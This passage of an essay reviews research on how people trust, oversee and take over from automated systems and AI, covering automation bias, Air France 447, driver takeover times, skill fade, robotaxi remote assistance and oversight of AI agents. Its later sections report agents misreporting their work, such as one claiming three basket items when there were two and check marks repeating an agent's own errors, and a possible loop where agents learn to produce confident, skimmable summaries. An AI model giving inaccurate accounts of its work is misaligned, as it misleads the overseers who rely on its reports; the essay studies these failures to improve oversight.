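A model of behaviour also has to include people's self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people chose on each trial whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. The coefficients imply that the odds of delegating were about 21 percent higher when people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14 percent lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher.

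The same experiment casts doubt on the smooth curves these models produce. On average, people changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, re-examined the 7,200 trials and found that 67 percent of the time people didn't change their estimate at all. When they did, they changed it by nearly the recommended amount, though this figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out the trials with no change. In some of those trials, people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, but the average would still describe few individual responses.

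Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability stays constant. Lou and colleagues question whether trust calibration will work as usual with AI agents, whose behaviour can change from one session to the next. After an update, a hundred old successes are partly evidence about a different machine. One could count only recent experience. One estimator in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the AI's accuracy over the last five interactions, but five are too few to estimate accuracy well. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time would get all five right in 59 percent of such samples and score 80 percent or less in the rest.

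### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They tested 1,372 people across three main experiments and a small online replication. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

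Participants with access to AI could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

In the third experiment, some people earned a small reward for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, while others received neither the reward nor the feedback. The table shows the share of puzzles solved in the two experiments, including puzzles on which people could consult the AI but chose not to.

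| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for those without it, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from the AI.

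The 80 percent figure overstates the harm. More than half the people without AI got the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is the better measure. Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender, but that would include someone who worked through the puzzle, made the tempting mistake and then saw the AI give the same answer.

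Using the AI was reasonable, because at the accuracies in the first experiment, access to it raised the average score as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, which fits the view that general trust is a poor substitute for knowing when a particular answer is wrong.

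People don't normally use chatbots designed to be wrong half the time, and participants in the first experiment got no feedback that would have revealed the errors. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* quotes Shaw saying that the experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". For example, a programmer can run the code an assistant writes to see whether it fails, whereas someone solving a puzzle gets no sign that an answer is wrong.

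### Testing the remedies

Rewards and feedback helped people reject the AI's bad advice, raising the share of its wrong answers that they overrode from 20 to 42 percent. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so seeing the AI fail didn't make them avoid it altogether.

But rewards and feedback didn't reduce the damage from bad advice. Without them, people scored about 12 points lower when the AI was wrong than they did with no AI. With them, people scored about 19 points lower. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people work harder on every puzzle, including those without AI, so some of the extra overriding may just reflect people solving more puzzles themselves. The comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback.

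Showing people the machine's confidence tells them more directly when to doubt it. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence displays improved the calibration of trust but didn't reliably improve the team's decisions. That makes sense, because knowing that the machine is unsure helps only if the person can do better on the same case. Lee and See describe a more successful example, a signal-detection task in which brighter displays marked the more reliable sources and people gave those sources more weight. People in that task only had to choose between sources and didn't need a better answer of their own.

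Explanations have a mixed record. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not consistently produce improvements, and one in which feedback on results affected trust more than making the model interpretable did. They also cite He and colleagues, who found that letting people discuss the AI's advice with it in a smooth conversation could increase over-reliance. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments suggested that feedback may be what makes explanations useful.

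Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, so they at least notice a disagreement. The physicians who tested CORA did this, but they still gave up some right answers when CORA was wrong. They also kept many wrong answers that it could have corrected, which suggests committing to an answer might make people slower to accept good advice. Since every physician answered first, the study can't show how much the order mattered.

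A machine can also apologise after a failure. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* summarises research indicating that repairing trust depends on what went wrong and how the offender responds. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could use recovery strategies when it detects an unexpected fall in its owner's trust. I am wary of this idea because trust ought to fall after a real failure, and a machine that apologises well could win it back without becoming more reliable.

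It would be more useful for the machine to show when the failure is likely to happen again. Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. If the rescue drone's operator learns that the software misses people in deep shade, they can check the shaded pictures and leave the rest to the software.

### Does a two-sided answer earn more trust?

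Lawless and colleagues predicted in 2013 that the best way to earn users' trust depends on what users expect. If users expect a single solution, their trust should increase when the system settles on one. If the facts are uncertain and users expect a discussion of competing choices, they should put more trust in a process that considers both sides. They did not test this prediction in the paper.

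The part about expectations has some indirect support. Lee and See report that a machine can lose its operator's trust by behaving differently from what the operator expects, even when it performs well. Cooper and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, argue that changes in trust depend on people's expectations as well as the machine's results. But neither claim addresses the difference between one-sided and two-sided answers.

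The experiments on second opinions and debate don't settle the matter either, because they mostly measured reliance or accuracy rather than trust. When Lu, Wang and Yin always showed people a second opinion, people relied less on the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. This isn't necessarily evidence against the prediction, because people could trust a system more for showing them both sides and still follow its first recommendation less often.

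A fair test would give people both settled and uncertain questions, and randomly assign them to see either one answer or a case for each side. It would measure trust in the system separately from reliance on each answer, and record whether the final decision was right. If two-sided answers raised trust on uncertain questions but didn't help people reject wrong answers, Lawless and colleagues would be right about trust, but designers would have little reason to use two-sided answers.

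## Attention, takeover and loss of skill

Even someone who trusts a machine the right amount can fail to take over safely when it goes wrong. Suppose an autopilot is steering a ferry towards a sandbank. The officer on watch might miss the falling depth reading, or see it and assume the sensor is faulty. Or the officer might understand the danger but, after a year without steering by hand, turn too late and too hard. A louder alarm would help only if the officer hadn't noticed the reading, and steering practice would help only if the officer had lost skill.

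### Situation awareness and automation bias

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, introduced the usual division of situation awareness into perception, understanding and anticipation. A ferry officer might read the depth as eight metres (perception), realise that the ferry must be off course because the chart shows 30 metres there (understanding), and work out that it will run aground in four minutes (anticipation). Researchers often measure all three by freezing a simulator without warning, blanking the screens and asking people what was going on.

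*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tended to perform better. The association was moderate, so skill, time and equipment may also affect performance.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite seeing it. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to what needed attention. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice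 that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

People follow wrong advice from automated aids for different reasons. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people didn't check all the readings needed to verify the advice, some saw contradictory readings but discounted them, and some looked at the readings without taking them in. Eye tracking would identify only the first group.

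Macnamara (2026) suggests that people may be especially susceptible to this bias with AI. The machines in the early studies followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input, whereas AI systems adapt to new inputs, and their designers often build them to imitate experts. This is plausible, although an assistant that gives different answers to the same question could make people more cautious.

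### When the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested how well people take over from automation. An expert system helped people with a navigation task at one of several levels, from offering advice to making every decision, and then failed. People who had been relying on full automation were slower to make decisions on their own, and low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions. They still perceived the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was that people had gone from actively working out decisions to passively watching the system make them.

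Better awareness doesn't guarantee a better recovery. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a fast-changing control task. People had better awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose among the options. As long as the computer worked, they performed best when it carried out the actions. But when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse.

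In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the versions within each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated the correlation, from −1 to +1, between that ranking and the results.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Workload people reported | −0.24 |
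| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |

This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments by the same research group, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

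The main challenge to the lumberjack effect came from a study in a nuclear power plant simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning studied experienced crews using four versions of a computerised procedure, from manual to highly automated. More automation didn't make crews significantly worse at handling a fault, and their awareness seemed to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect had little to offer designers of complex systems.

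Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computerised procedure kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it. The study had only eight crews, and it measured awareness by asking which readings were important, which an experienced operator could answer without knowing their current values. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that it was still unsettled whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

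Accidents show that experienced operators lose track of automated systems. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviewed research on complacency and listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. Endsley later judged that 58 percent of them involved poor situation awareness or a crew that was out of the loop. These cases don't prove that less automation would have been safer, because a list of accidents can't show how often automation prevented one.

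Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes an "automation conundrum" much like Bainbridge's ironies: the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be ready to take over. A company can therefore reduce the number of failures while making each one harder to recover from. For example, if a system fails 100 times a year and its operators recover from 90, ten failures cause harm. That number would stay the same if improvements cut the failures to 20 but operators recovered from only half of them.

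### Taking back the wheel

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 driving studies in 2019 and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over, whereas the alert at Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. The averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and faster once they had experienced a takeover.

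An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit because it hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. When Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent situations, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers also need time to regain full control once they are holding the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over.

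Automation seems to reduce drivers' awareness mainly by freeing them to do other things. De Winter, Martens and colleagues (2014) reviewed earlier experiments and found that drivers of highly automated cars completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers. With automation, drivers who were motivated or told to look for objects on the road could be more aware than manual drivers, but those busy with other tasks were less aware. The effect of partial automation is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research as mixed, with some studies finding that workload was about the same as in manual driving.

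Drivers also judge their own readiness badly, so their answers would be unreliable if a car asked whether they were ready to take over. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment in which people using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand.

Making drivers watch the road does not ensure that they take over in time either. In a Volvo Cars experiment published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, 76 people supervised a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then approached either a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag without braking or steering away. Twenty-one drivers, almost 30 percent, let the car hit the object while they were looking at it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders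 had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

These drivers had noticed the object but hadn't understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. The car had driven well for half an hour, and that had affected their expectations more than the instructions had. An attention monitor that checks only eyes and hands would not have detected the problem.

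### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, but one of the two co-pilots noticed the handover and took the controls within about a second. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

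A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the co-pilot at the controls mostly kept it raised. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The ice caused false speed readings for about a minute at most. At first, the pilots only had to keep the nose and engine power roughly where they were and work through a checklist. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and flown on safely.

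The instruments made the stall hard to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings they needed to detect a stall as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He therefore heard the alarm when he took the correct action, but not when he took the wrong one. The guidance bars on the pilots' displays also disappeared and reappeared, at times directing the pilots to raise the nose. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall.

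The co-pilots had also not trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling a loss of airspeed readings there. They had little chance to acquire this skill, although the accident is often described as a case of automation eroding pilots' skills. The BEA concluded that the design of the warnings and pilots' training could not reliably produce the response that safety depended on.

The case also shows that the ways an overseer can fail are hard to separate. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether the co-pilots didn't take in the stall warning or heard it and disbelieved it. Poor handling put the aircraft into the stall, and hand-flying practice might have prevented the first steep climb. The aircraft then stayed in the stall because the co-pilots didn't understand what was happening, and at that point a clearer display would probably have helped more than hand-flying practice.

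### The arithmetic of rare errors

An attentive overseer can still do harm. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, one of which is wrong. An overseer who catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly intervenes in 5 percent of sound decisions makes, on average, 0.8 useful interventions and about 50 needless ones. The ratio of useful to needless interventions depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong.

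| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Useful interventions | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 45 |

If every needless intervention replaces a right decision with a wrong one, the overseer reduces accuracy from 99.9 percent to about 95 percent. Oversight is then worthwhile only if missing an error does more than 62 times as much harm as a needless intervention. A pharmacist who can stop a fatal dose with a phone call easily meets this standard, but someone who overrules a very accurate diagnostic program on a hunch probably doesn't.

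The overseer can improve the balance between useful and needless interventions by asking for a second look before overruling the machine. If a colleague reviews each suspicious case, confirming 90 percent of the real errors and clearing 95 percent of the false alarms, the useful interventions fall only from 0.8 to 0.72, while the needless ones fall from 50 to 2.5. This works only when there is time to wait, which a driver doesn't have.

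Rare errors also make it hard for an overseer to stay good at the job. Someone who reviews 100 decisions a day encounters a real error about once every two working weeks. If they learn how their interventions turned out, they find that about 62 of every 63 were mistaken, and could sensibly decide to intervene less. They would make fewer needless interventions, but probably also miss more errors.

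People are worse at finding rare things than common ones, even when searching is their only task. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors in a test full of them may therefore catch far fewer in everyday work, where errors are rare.

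### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Skills fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge's warning about fading manual skill therefore needs some adjustment for pilots, who seem to lose these mental skills sooner than their ability to fly by hand.

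The best-known evidence from medicine is a Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

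A fall of six percentage points in three months is worrying, but it may have causes other than loss of skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without the software, so the two groups may have differed. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies after the software arrived, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced the software. It also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks of unaided work.

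In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

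Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, although one short session can't show what happens over a career. The experiment also points to a different problem, which is that trainees who have always used the software never developed the skill, whereas experienced doctors who have lost some of it may regain it with practice. A hospital could employ well-practised supervisors for years before finding that nobody has the skill to replace them.

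### People supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". The user tires of approving requests, does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to tell a good result from a bad one.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users could make the agents worse. If a company treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agents on them, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents will then produce more of those summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed system. Some of its other evidence is also indirect. It cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but less brain activity during an easier task doesn't show that someone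 has lost an ability.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and requires the user to keep track of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough when the agents keep changing.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started, by listing forbidden actions, agreeing a plan and splitting the job into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, they reviewed the results with the help of four shortcuts:

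- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first three save time and often work, though tests are only as good as the person or agent who wrote them. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying, because it removes the check where the person is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked legitimate. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although different AI models often make the same errors.

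Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when people gave agents smaller jobs. For small jobs, it was reasonable to check the result without watching the agent work. Someone who does this after an agent has worked all day has much more to check, and the developers already found it hard to review code they hadn't written.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find errors made by an agent that uses a web browser. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the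 six participants noticed.

The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed errors often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there. However, the tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

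In the final study, the researchers compared the ordinary record of the agent's actions with a display that linked a full record to the list of requirements and assumptions. People who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds to do so with the new display, down from 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

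Confidence changed more. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display. With the new display, people were more confident when they missed an error than when they found one. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. It is still a serious warning for designers, since someone who feels sure is unlikely to look again. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed. The marks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so they repeated its mistakes.

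### What might keep an overseer effective

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Few have been tested directly with AI agents, so the evidence for them comes mostly from older research.

A company can plant known errors in an agent's work to measure how often the overseer catches them. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a manager would need about 50,000 decisions to see how someone handles 50 real errors. Fifty planted errors could show the same thing in a week. If the overseer catches 40 of them, the overseer's true catch rate is probably between about 67 and 89 percent. The manager also has to count needless interventions, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

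Planted errors might also keep people alert by making errors less rare, but that takes many more of them. To raise the error rate from 0.1 to 10 percent, the manager would have to add 110 planted errors to every 1,000 real decisions, which is a lot of extra work. The planted errors also have to resemble real mistakes, and they can't include kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. If the overseer approves a planted error, the system must remove it before it reaches a patient or a customer.

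Regular practice without the machine is the most direct remedy for fading skill. According to The Straits Times, airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, but Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating and diagnosing faults without help. Doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies, so that no patient gets a less thorough examination for the sake of training. Programmers could write a small feature or find a fault unaided every week. Such practice takes time from the work the machine was supposed to speed up, so employers will be tempted to cut it when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

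Training can also include the machine's failures. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka saw no easy answers but thought the most immediate step was to point out potential errors during training. The Volvo drivers show that telling people about such errors has limits. Putting drivers in a car that fails to brake on a test track seems more likely to change what they expect.

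Better displays can help people understand a problem if the displays show what the machine assumed and what information it couldn't find. For example, "Youth price not found, so I estimated $20" gives an aquarium visitor a figure to check, while "calculated the family's savings" doesn't. Designers should test a display by counting the errors people catch with it, because people can become faster and more confident while still missing as many errors.

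Employers can change the job as well as the interface. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating people between aided and unaided work, and choosing overseers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a developer who knows the company times reviews could leave one open without reading it.

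## One operator, many machines

Autonomous machines save little labour if each one needs its own supervisor, so companies and armed forces want one person to oversee several. The number of machines one person can run effectively is the span of control, which roboticists call fan-out.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

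fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a rescue drone can search for 4 minutes before it needs a new instruction, which takes the operator 1 minute to give. The operator can instruct four other drones during those 4 minutes, so the fan-out is 4/1 + 1, or 5.

The formula is easy to game. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful. The formula also doesn't measure the quality of the operator's attention. An operator who gives each drone 10 seconds instead of a minute has a fan-out of 25, even if 10 seconds is too short to notice anything wrong.

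### Waiting for help

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 1 minute, the fan-out drops from 5 to 4/(1 + 1) + 1, or 3. This correction makes most sense when the drone is waiting because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Each drone then takes up two minutes of the operator's time, one idle and one helping, so three drones fill the six-minute cycle. If the drone is waiting because the operator is busy helping another one, the operator isn't idle during that minute, and the formula underestimates the fan-out.

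In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. Problems they hadn't noticed caused 63 percent of the drones' waiting time when the mission needed little replanning, and 72 percent when it needed a lot. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software.

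The 36 percent cut came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. It backfired because operators became absorbed in adjusting the future schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

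*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that both formulas overestimate fan-out because they don't distinguish between how long a robot can work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. If the operator returns to the rescue drone after 2 minutes when it could have worked alone for 4, the fan-out is 3. If the operator expects it to last 8 minutes, the drone sits idle for 4. How well the operator's trust is calibrated therefore affects how many machines they can run, as well as how safely they can run them.

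Several machines may also need help at once. Suppose each of the five drones needs help at random times, on average 4 minutes after it was last helped, and helping it takes 1 minute on average. By standard queueing theory, a drone waits an average of about 1.2 minutes for the operator, even though the operator is busy only 80 percent of the time. With three drones, the average wait is less than half a minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, which is another reason to plan for three drones rather than five.

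### Robotaxis and the San Francisco blackout

Robotaxi companies report many more machines per person. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. That ratio includes cars that aren't on the road. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) gives 20 cars per operator for Pony AI and 40 for WeRide, two Chinese companies. WeRide had reported 10 a year earlier, and in Saudi Arabia it still had three cars per operator.

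Waymo can manage with so few assistants because they don't watch the cars. When a car's software is uncertain, for example about how to get around an obstacle, it sends a question, and an assistant replies within seconds on average. The car keeps control, can reject the advice, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Seventy assistants working around the clock could give each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips less than two minutes of attention. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often people help their cars, so nobody outside the companies can say how much attention the cars need.

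This arrangement works only if the car requests help when it needs it and the assistant answers correctly. The same Senate report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had driven into an active construction closure. More assistants won't help if a car doesn't recognise that a road is closed. Such failures can occur despite a good average record. Waymo says that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

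On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm it is safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

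The company counted 829 cars that drove in the affected area that day and 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

An average of 43 cars per assistant doesn't show the workload on a day like this, because one event made many cars send the same request. If 400 cars send requests within the same minute and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants need almost three minutes to clear the queue, and more requests arrive while they work. Doubling the staff would halve the delay but leave most of them idle on ordinary days. Waymo chose a better remedy by letting staff mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and one human decision can replace hundreds.

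### Wingman aircraft

The US Air Force is developing autonomous aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. In War on the Rocks, a test pilot describes the change from flying an aircraft to supervising it as becoming "something like a dog handler". On the first live flight with the autonomy software, the aircraft only had to hold its altitude and speed and stay inside a box on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

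Pilots normally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. The test pilot argues that this habit will waste much of what autonomous aircraft can offer, because their software may find a good solution that no person anticipated. For example, if one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, the aircraft might cut across the area instead of following the new boundary. The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual that teaches operators to judge unexpected behaviour on its merits and that includes the operator's available attention in its risk calculations.

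This is sensible, but judging a surprise takes longer than stopping it. If the extra judgment doubles the interaction time in the earlier example from 1 minute to 2, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3. In a fight, the pilot may not have even one minute. A workable compromise would be to let the aircraft act unexpectedly within firm limits, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, and make it break off automatically if it crosses them. The test pilot's intervention fits this rule, because it is risky to wait and see whether a strange turn near other aircraft is a good move.

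### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which weapons to use. The article raises the question of when exhausted analysts begin to "rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations. It gives no figures on how often this happens in Ukraine, but it might happen because the software can identify so many targets.

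Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each without a break. An army could find 25 analysts, so volume alone doesn't make real approval impossible. But if it assigns only five, each target gets one minute, and that staffing decision makes approval a formality.

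Extra staff can't solve the problem of speed. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. According to the article, waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules set beforehand. I find this convincing for a weapon that attacks uncrewed drones in airspace that friendly aircraft have left. The argument is much weaker for automating the choice of targets on the ground, where people may be present and there is often time to look again.

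### Agents that ask for permission

People who use software agents can also end up supervising several at once. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had each participant run three web tasks at the same time. Eight of the 12 wanted to do something else while the agent worked. Returning was hard because the logs were long and repetitive, and one participant said it was difficult to go back to a point after missing it. One agent ordering a pizza reported adding three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained two.

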